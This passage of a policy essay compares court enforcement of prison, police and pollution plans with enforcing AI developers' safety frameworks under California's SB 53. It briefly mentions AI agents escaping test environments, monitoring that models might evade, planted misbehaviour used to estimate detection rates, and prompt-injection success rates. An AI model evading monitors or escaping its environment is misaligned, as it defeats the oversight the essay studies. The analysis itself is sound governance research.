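The rules for changing such a decree come from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), another U.S. Supreme Court case. Boston's jail dated from 1848, and in 1973 a federal judge held that its conditions were unconstitutional. An appeals court later ordered the jail to close unless officials produced a plan for an adequate one, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail*. Officials designed a new jail with 309 single cells, expecting the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226. In 1979 the judge entered a consent decree that incorporated their whole architectural plan.

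The number of prisoners rose instead, and by 1984 nobody had started building. The judge allowed a larger jail in 1985. In 1989, with construction under way, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, and the judge refused.

The justices told the judge to reconsider under a more flexible test. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a party that wants to change the decree must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that its proposal is suitably tailored to that change. Inconvenience isn't enough, and a party that saw the problem coming when it signed has a much heavier burden. Even if some change is justified, the judge should not cut the whole decree down to the constitutional minimum.

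The opinion also shows a risk of asking a court to adopt a whole safety plan. Because the decree included the entire architectural plan, officials technically needed the judge's permission for any change until a 1985 amendment exempted some. The justices thought that minor details, such as paint colour, should be easy to change, and that judges could avoid the problem by writing less detailed decrees. An order against an AI developer should therefore require a monitoring system to cover 99% of agent runs, but not specify which software the company must use.

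A company might find it harder than a county to get a decree changed. Before *Rufo*, some courts demanded proof of a "grievous wrong", a phrase from an old case about meat-packing companies. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts disagreed about whether *Rufo*'s flexible test applied outside cases about public institutions, for example in antitrust cases. A strict test would suit AI badly, because a testing method that was sensible when the developer signed the decree could be obsolete a year later.

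### The special limits on prison orders

Congress set tighter limits on court orders about prisons in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. The Act's main section on remedies, *18 USC 3626* (OpenJurist), lets a federal judge order only relief that is narrowly drawn, goes no further than necessary to correct the violation, and is the least intrusive way of doing so. The judge must also give substantial weight to any harm to public safety. The Act doesn't authorise judges to order a state to build prisons or raise taxes.

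These limits also apply to consent decrees. A federal judge can't approve the parts of a prison department's plan that go beyond what is necessary, even if the department offered them. The department can put those parts in a private agreement, but if it breaks the agreement, the prisoners can only revive their federal lawsuit or seek a remedy in state court.

The Act also makes orders easy to challenge. Two years after a judge grants an order, either side can ask to end it, and can ask again a year after each refusal. To keep the order, the judge must find in writing that a violation is still going on and that the order remains necessary and narrow. If the judge hasn't ruled within 30 days, or 90 with an extension, the order is suspended until the judge does. In *Gilmore v. People of the State of California* (OpenJurist), the Ninth Circuit upheld the rules on ending orders.

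California's prison case has continued for decades despite these rules because the violations continued. Elsewhere, supervision often ends more quietly. *Aging Injunctions and the Legacy of Institutional Reform Litigation* (2017), a law review article, describes some orders that expire on a date written into them and others that people stop enforcing. According to Kelley's *Saving 60(b)(5)* (2016), *Horne* has also made it easier for governments to seek an end to supervision.

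None of the Act's limits protects an AI developer. If California wins its case against OpenAI, the Act will not give the company a right to demand that the state prove its case again after two years.

### Who can complain about a developer?

Prisoners can sue over their own treatment, so the California case continued no matter who governed the state. No comparable group can sue over an untested AI model, because the people at risk don't know that they will be harmed.

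Giving everyone a right to sue would not fully solve this. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Horne*, someone who sues in federal court must have an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it. A prisoner who can't see a psychiatrist meets this test, but a person who fears that an untested model will help somebody attack the power grid probably doesn't. State courts have their own rules, so California's legislature could let more people sue there.

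A company hacked by an AI agent could sue for its losses, but only after the harm that safety plans are meant to prevent. A public official can more easily sue early, though the public then depends on that official's willingness to act.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information valuable because competitors don't have it. Disclosure can destroy that value permanently, so a developer has a legitimate reason to protect the details of how it trains a model. It is much harder to see why the fact that it skipped a promised test would be a trade secret.

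Courts regularly deal with trade secrets, and a judge can let only the other side's lawyers and experts see them or seal part of the record. Trade secrecy is therefore a better reason to withhold something from the public than from a court. Public bodies also hold confidential information, such as prisoners' medical records, but a prison's staff list has no commercial value to a competitor.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

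A developer can argue that a law requiring it to publish a safety plan violates its freedom of speech. A prison department usually can't, because the First Amendment protects people and companies from the government, and the department is part of the government.

X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, used this argument against a 2022 California law. The law required large social media platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about posts in those categories. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that X would probably succeed in showing that requiring these reports was unconstitutional.

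The legal test depended on whether the reports were commercial speech. Courts apply a lenient test when a state makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. When a state compels non-commercial speech on a particular subject, they apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The judges thought the reports were not commercial because they were not advertisements, the companies had no economic reason to write them, and they would reveal the companies' opinions on bitterly disputed political questions. California argued that it only wanted transparency, and the judges replied, "transparency into what?" The state did not argue that its law could survive strict scrutiny.

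The ruling does not settle what would happen to SB 53. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether California could make platforms disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, if the requirement did not mention contested categories. The state would argue that a safety framework is like those terms because it describes the company's own tests, thresholds and security. The developer would reply that experts dispute which risks are catastrophic and how to manage them, and that SB 53 makes it take a position. The state's comparison seems stronger for test results than for a developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable.

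A closer parallel may be an August 2024 ruling in which the same court blocked a California requirement that online platforms report how their products might expose children to harmful but lawful material and how they would reduce that risk. According to AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, the judges objected that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". Like a safety framework, these reports assess risks and describe safeguards. But SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it puts much less pressure on companies to suppress lawful speech. A developer might still raise the same objection to a safeguard that stops a model from answering questions about viruses.

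Even a successful free-speech challenge would leave other ways to enforce safety. It would threaten duties to publish and report, but not necessarily a duty to test a model or an order to install a monitoring system. SB 53 is more vulnerable to such a challenge than a law that directly required testing, because it enforces a framework that the developer has to publish. A deception claim avoids the compelled-speech problem because it concerns statements the company chose to make. The company could still argue that its framework was not commercial speech, which would give it more protection against such a claim.

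### Stopping a product

A court can order a company to withdraw a model, but it usually can't close a prison system or a police force. In *Rufo*, an appeals court was prepared to close a jail, but the prisoners would have had to go elsewhere. Federal law also makes releasing prisoners a last resort. According to the OpenJurist text, only a three-judge panel can order it, and only if crowding is the main cause of the violation, a milder order has failed, and the state has had a reasonable time to comply.

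This difference helps whoever is enforcing an AI company's safety plan, because a judge who can halt a release may never have to take over the company's management.

An order to pause can do a developer lasting harm, because customers who switch to a rival may not return, and researchers may follow them. If the rival is less careful, the order could also increase the overall risk. These effects are still a weak reason to excuse a developer that has broken its promises, since the money it saved by skipping a test may have helped it get ahead.

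Unlike a state prison department, a developer can also move some of its work elsewhere. It could train a model in another state or country, or stop selling it where the rules are strictest. Moving its head office probably wouldn't help much if the law applied to anyone selling to Californians, but moving risky internal tests might.

### When governments change

An election can quickly end supervision, as police reform shows. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the US Justice Department agreed to consent decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis over their police forces, after investigations that followed the police killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. Judges had not yet approved either decree when President Trump took office, and in May 2025 the department moved to drop both cases. It argued that such decrees take control of the police away from local communities,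 which is a version of the democratic objection. Both cities, however, had agreed to the reforms.

At that point, Minneapolis had a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. A state court can enforce that agreement, and an independent evaluator checks compliance. Louisville had no similar agreement and went back to a voluntary plan. The local plan its mayor announced kept many of the proposed reforms and provided for an independent monitor, but no court had ordered the city to follow it.

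The timing made a large difference. If judges had already entered the decrees, the Justice Department could not have ended them just by changing its mind. It would have had to persuade the judges to release the cities.

Political change can affect enforcement against private companies in the same way when a single office controls it, as the Justice Department did with Boeing. A future attorney general of California could decide not to seek penalties under SB 53, or could settle the case against OpenAI for a small sum. An injunction would be more durable, but somebody would still have to tell the judge if OpenAI broke it.

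### Which lessons apply to AI developers?

A second enforcer would be useful, as it was in Minneapolis. Delaware's attorney general already fills that role for OpenAI's restructuring promises. California could create a second enforcer for SB 53 by letting a state regulator or a district attorney sue when the state's attorney general does not.

The test from *Rufo* should also work well for AI. A developer that wanted to drop a safeguard would have to show what had changed and why the replacement suited the new circumstances. Going to a judge for every adjustment would take too long, so an order could let a monitor approve small changes and leave the important ones to the court.

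Asking the defendant to draft the remedy will work less well for AI until legislators set a minimum level of protection. The judge in the prison case could reject a draft that fell short of the Eighth Amendment, but California has no such standard for AI safety.

Courts should not give a private developer as much time to comply as they gave states. Judges gave states years, partly out of respect for elected officials and partly because they could not close the institutions. A developer does not answer to voters, and a deadline several years away could come after every model it was meant to cover has been retired. Judges should also worry less about large fines, because the money would come from owners who profit when the company cuts corners, not from taxpayers.

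Receivership is the least promising tool to copy, since a judge can stop a dangerous AI test without it. A receiver would also struggle to find expert staff outside the industry, and the developer's own researchers could leave for a competitor. A monitor with the power to pause a test until a judge hears the dispute would intrude less and could act before the test did any harm.

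## Does enforcing self-written plans reduce harm?

A court can make an organisation follow its safety plan without making anyone safer. The plan may call for the wrong measures, or the organisation may carry them out so badly that they change little. A claim that enforcement "works" could therefore refer to any of three outcomes:

| | The plan exists | The organisation follows it | Harm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
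| Chemical plant | It writes a plan to use fewer toxic chemicals | It changes its production process | Fewer people fall ill |
| Police department | It agrees to a set of reforms | It trains officers and reviews their use of force | Officers injure fewer people unlawfully |
| AI developer | It publishes a safety framework | It runs the promised tests and applies the safeguards | Its models cause less damage |

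Judges and monitors spend most of their time on the second outcome because they can check it against records. The third is the reason for having a plan, but the second does not guarantee it, as PG&E's tree clearing showed.

### Why is it hard to credit enforcement with a fall in harm?

Courts and regulators tend to pursue the organisations with the worst records, and a bad record is partly bad luck. Suppose 100 police departments are equally well run and each averages 20 serious complaints a year. In a given year, chance alone would leave the worst five with about 30 each. If a court then supervised those five, their complaints would probably fall back to about 20 the next year even if the supervision achieved nothing, and the court would seem to have cut complaints by a third.

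The bias can also make enforcement look less effective than it is. An organisation that has failed for decades may have deeper problems than its peers, such as old buildings or a shortage of staff, and would probably do worse than them with or without a court order. California's prisons recorded their highest suicide rate in 2024, after almost thirty years of court supervision, but nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

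Harm may also be falling everywhere. Since the late 1980s, American factories have reported releases of certain toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, Fung and O'Rourke report that releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and they credit the register. A state that passed a new pollution law during those years could have credited the law with a large improvement that would have happened anyway.

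Companies can take credit for such trends. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) raise this problem for voluntary pollution programmes, which a firm can join when it already expects its emissions to fall.

Closer scrutiny also changes what people report. Suppose officers in a police department use excessive force 1,000 times a year and the department records half of these incidents. After a monitor arrives, the true number falls to 800, but the department now records 90% of them. Recorded incidents rise from 500 to 720 even though officers are using excessive force less often. If officers respond to the monitor by hiding more incidents, recorded incidents could instead fall while the true number rises. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* describes the same problem in the factory register. When regulators monitor plants more closely, reported releases could go up or down,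 depending on how well the regulators can verify the reports.

Random assignment deals with selection and background trends, which is why the Gujarat auditor experiment is such strong evidence. But judges can't choose which prisons to supervise by lottery, so researchers usually have to compare the change in the supervised group with the change in a similar group that nobody supervised:

*estimated effect = change in the supervised group − change in the comparison group*

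If releases fell by 52% (an invented figure) in states with a new law and by 45% in other states, the estimated effect of the law would be the difference, 7 percentage points. This estimate is right only if releases would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the law. Researchers can make that assumption more plausible, but they can't prove it.

### Did pollution-prevention planning reduce pollution?

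The most relevant comparison of this kind concerns management-based regulation, which makes firms write their own risk plans. Fourteen American states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, requiring each plant to review its production and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the rules with those that were not.

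The study found that total releases, measured in pounds, fell more at the plants that had to plan. These plants were also more likely to practise *source reduction*, which means changing a product or process so that it creates less waste.

The sample is large, and the comparison with other states removes the national trend. But states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger environmental groups or stricter inspectors. Plants also reported their own releases. A plant could lower its reported total by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as harmful. Total pounds are only a rough measure of harm, because a pound of one chemical may do far more damage than a pound of another.

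A more basic limitation for the question of enforcement is that Bennear tested whether requiring plants to plan helped, not whether requiring them to follow their plans did. The Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer describe required firms to write a plan but left them free to ignore it. If laws like that reduced pollution, it was probably because planning showed managers cheaper ways of working, which they adopted without any threat of a penalty.

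Researchers also knew little about whether source reduction lowered pollution. According to *The impact of pollution prevention*, plants reporting to the register had carried out 370,000 source-reduction projects, yet most research on their results consisted of case studies of particular companies or chemical processes. These case studies probably overstate the benefits, because companies and researchers may be more likely to write up successful projects than failed ones. Even with a perfect record of completed projects, a regulator would not have known how much pollution they had prevented.

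These results probably transfer to AI only in part. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning alone is enough when carrying out the plan is profitable for the firm. A chemical plant that wastes less raw material saves money, but an AI developer that delays a model to test it usually loses money. Planning might still help by revealing a cheap safeguard that nobody had considered. For expensive safeguards, Bennear's findings give little reason to expect developers to follow their plans without enforcement.

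### When do companies keep promises to police themselves?

A company can easily promise to police itself as a symbolic gesture and change nothing. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises lead to better compliance, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises under three conditions:

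- Regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- They had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- They had a reasonably good record of compliance.

The first result supports outside inspection, including of competitors. One possible reason is that managers worry less about losing business by being careful when they expect inspectors to catch careless rivals. This is encouraging for SB 53 in one respect, since the law applies to every large frontier developer. But SB 53 provides no inspectors, so it lacks the surveillance that seemed to produce this result.

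The second result is a problem for courts, because organisations under court supervision nearly always write their plans under threat. California's prison department, for example, helped to write its plan after losing a trial. Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's sense that it ought to comply. Managers who adopt a plan because they think it is right may keep to it even when nobody is checking, while those who adopt it under threat may do only enough to avoid the penalty.

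The regulators' choice of targets could account for some of this. They may threaten the facilities they trust least, and those facilities might have broken their promises anyway. Short and Toffel report past compliance as a separate factor, but inspectors often know things about a plant that its compliance record doesn't show.

The third result is that facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, although their improvement would matter most. This suggests that a self-written plan is unlikely to reform a failing organisation. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties.

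The second result concerns a threat aimed at one company while it is writing its plan. That is different from a known penalty for everyone who breaks a plan, so the result is not a case against penalties in general. The results are compatible with a system in which developers write their plans before they are in trouble, inspectors visit every developer, and developers are penalised only if they break their promises. The study did not test that system as a whole.

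### What happened after federal intervention in police departments?

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to investigate and sue police departments with a "pattern or practice" of misconduct. Most of these lawsuits end in a consent decree. The plan in the decree is negotiated, so it is less self-written than an AI framework, but the city has agreed to it and a court can enforce it.

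*Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017) examined whether people filed fewer civil rights lawsuits against the police after these interventions in 23 jurisdictions that the Justice Department had targeted. Section 1983 is the federal statute that lets people sue officials who violate their rights. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, lawsuits may have become less frequent after a department went through the process, but the benefit may not have lasted.

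The double "may" is appropriate because twenty-three places is a small sample, and the Justice Department chose them for their problems, so some improvement was likely anyway. Lawsuits are also an indirect measure of misconduct. People often sue long after the event, so a fall in lawsuits this year may reflect better policing two years ago. Publicity from a federal investigation could hide a real improvement by encouraging victims to sue, and a city could appear to improve just by settling more complaints before anyone files a lawsuit.

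If the benefit does fade, departments may be slipping back once the monitor leaves. Alternatively, the early fall may have been partly a return from an unusually bad period that never depended on the decree. Longer supervision would help in the first case but waste money in the second. Checking whether lawsuits rose again soon after supervision ended in each city, whatever year that was, could help separate the two explanations.

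The Center for American Progress (2021), a liberal think tank, makes a more confident claim on much weaker evidence. It cites its own 2020 analysis, according to which violent crime fell in ten jurisdictions that had fulfilled their reform agreements with the Justice Department. The analysis leaves out departments that never fulfilled theirs, and reform may be easier to complete in a city where crime is falling. The agreements also mainly address police misconduct rather than violent crime.

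If officers respond to an investigation by making fewer stops, they may violate fewer people's rights but also prevent fewer crimes. In a recent study of the 2011 federal investigation of Seattle's police, Campbell describes the research on whether officers pull back in this way as unsettled. Some studies found that oversight reduced policing activity, while others, including Devi and Fryer (2020) and Ba and Rivera (2024), suggest that it doesn't always do so. Researchers have good evidence that hiring more officers reduces crime, but they know much less about which police activities are responsible. A department might therefore be able to make fewer stops without reducing public safety, if it gave up the stops that do little to prevent crime.

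The event that led to an investigation makes the investigation's effect harder to measure. Federal investigators often arrive after a notorious killing, as they did in Minneapolis and Louisville. The killing may make residents less willing to call the police and officers less willing to leave their cars. If so, a researcher who compares crime before and after the investigation would attribute the killing's effects to the investigation. Comparing investigations that followed such an event with ones that didn't would help, although the cities in the two groups may differ in other ways.

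### Inspection, measurable targets and sanctions

Outside inspection is the best-supported feature of enforcement. Short and Toffel link it to organisations keeping their promises, and in Gujarat plants cut their pollution after researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Neither study fully isolates the effect of inspection, because Short and Toffel could not assign it at random and the Gujarat researchers changed several things at once. But both results favour inspection despite the studies' different weaknesses, which makes the conclusion more believable.

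The argument for measurable targets is mostly an inference from court cases. A judge can more easily find a breach of a numerical limit, as in the California prison case, but the prisons still exceeded their limit for years. None of these studies compared organisations with precise plans to similar ones with vague plans. Precise targets probably improve enforcement, but whether they reduce harm depends on how closely they track it.

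The evidence on sanctions is mixed. In Yonkers, escalating fines made the council pass a housing law within weeks, but California's prisons remained far short of their target after more than $100 million in fines. These cases suggest that a credible threat of a further sanction works when an organisation can comply but chooses not to. It does much less when the organisation lacks the staff or skill, which is one reason judges have turned to receivers. This too is an inference from a handful of cases, which differed in many ways besides the sanction.

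Large AI developers seem to resemble Yonkers more than the prisons. They have money and skilled staff, and most of the promises in their frameworks concern tests they already know how to run. The comparison doesn't apply to safeguards that nobody has yet made reliable, such as monitoring that a capable model can't evade. A fine can make a company spend more on developing these safeguards but can't guarantee that they will work.

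### What would show whether AI frameworks reduce harm?

Nobody can yet measure the effect of enforcement on AI developers with much confidence. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that most governance frameworks for general-purpose AI were too new to assess whether they would achieve their safety aims. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so by early December any study of its effects could draw on at most eleven months of data.

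Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to learn whether enforcement works by waiting and counting them. Suppose the industry has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and enforcement cuts this to 1%. That would be a large benefit, but the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would be about 82% (0.98¹⁰) without enforcement and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

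They would have to count smaller failures instead, such as an agent escaping its test environment. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without the number of agents the company ran and the period covered. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 agents a month and loses control of one in 10,000, or 20 in total. The next month, with a new safeguard, it loses control of 10. If the safeguard had no effect, chance would still split the 30 incidents at least this favourably about 5% of the time. With 60 incidents in three months and then 30 in the next three, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Useful evidence could arrive within months if developers recorded incidents and how many agents they ran.

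The records would also need a correction for detection, since better monitoring finds more incidents. A monitor can estimate the detection rate from the share of planted misbehaviour that the system catches. If a developer recorded 20 incidents when its system caught half the planted cases, the true number was probably about 40. If it later records 27 while catching 90%, the true number is about 30, so incidents have fallen by a quarter even though the recorded number rose. The correction will be too small if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind.

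Developers would have to link each incident to their safety plan as well. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading firms with formal frameworks often lack a system for doing this. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world results. For every incident, a useful record would state whether the plan contained a relevant promise and whether the developer kept it:

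| | What the incident suggests |
|---|---|
| The developer broke a relevant promise | Enforcing the plan might have prevented the incident |
| The developer kept the promise | The safeguard was too weak, and enforcing the plan wouldn't have helped |
| The plan had no relevant promise | The plan needs to cover more |

Regulators should concentrate on compliance if most incidents fell in the first row, and on making developers write better plans if most fell in the other two.

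An existing trend in AI could also mislead researchers about the effect of SB 53. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate that developers reported for these attacks fell somewhat across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, before the law took effect, although attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the rate keeps falling, the law's supporters will need to show that it is falling faster than it would without the law.

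Finding a comparison group will be difficult. Bennear could compare plants in different states, but a developer doesn't normally train a separate model for each state, so a Californian rule may change what the company does everywhere. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will be hard to evaluate for the same reason if developers extend the audited practices to all their models. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, but there are too few companies near that line for a reliable result.

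Because there are so few companies to compare, a regulator could randomise which promises it inspects instead. Suppose ten developers each make 20 checkable promises. The regulator picks ten of each developer's promises by lottery and tells the developer it will inspect those this year. Afterwards, an independent team checks all 200. If developers kept 90 of the 100 promises on the inspection list and only 70 of the other 100, inspection probably raised compliance. Some of the gap could come from developers moving staff from the unlisted promises to the listed ones, so the regulator should also compare the total number kept with the previous year's. The experiment would measure only whether developers followed their plans, but combined with corrected incident counts, it could show whether following them made the models safer.
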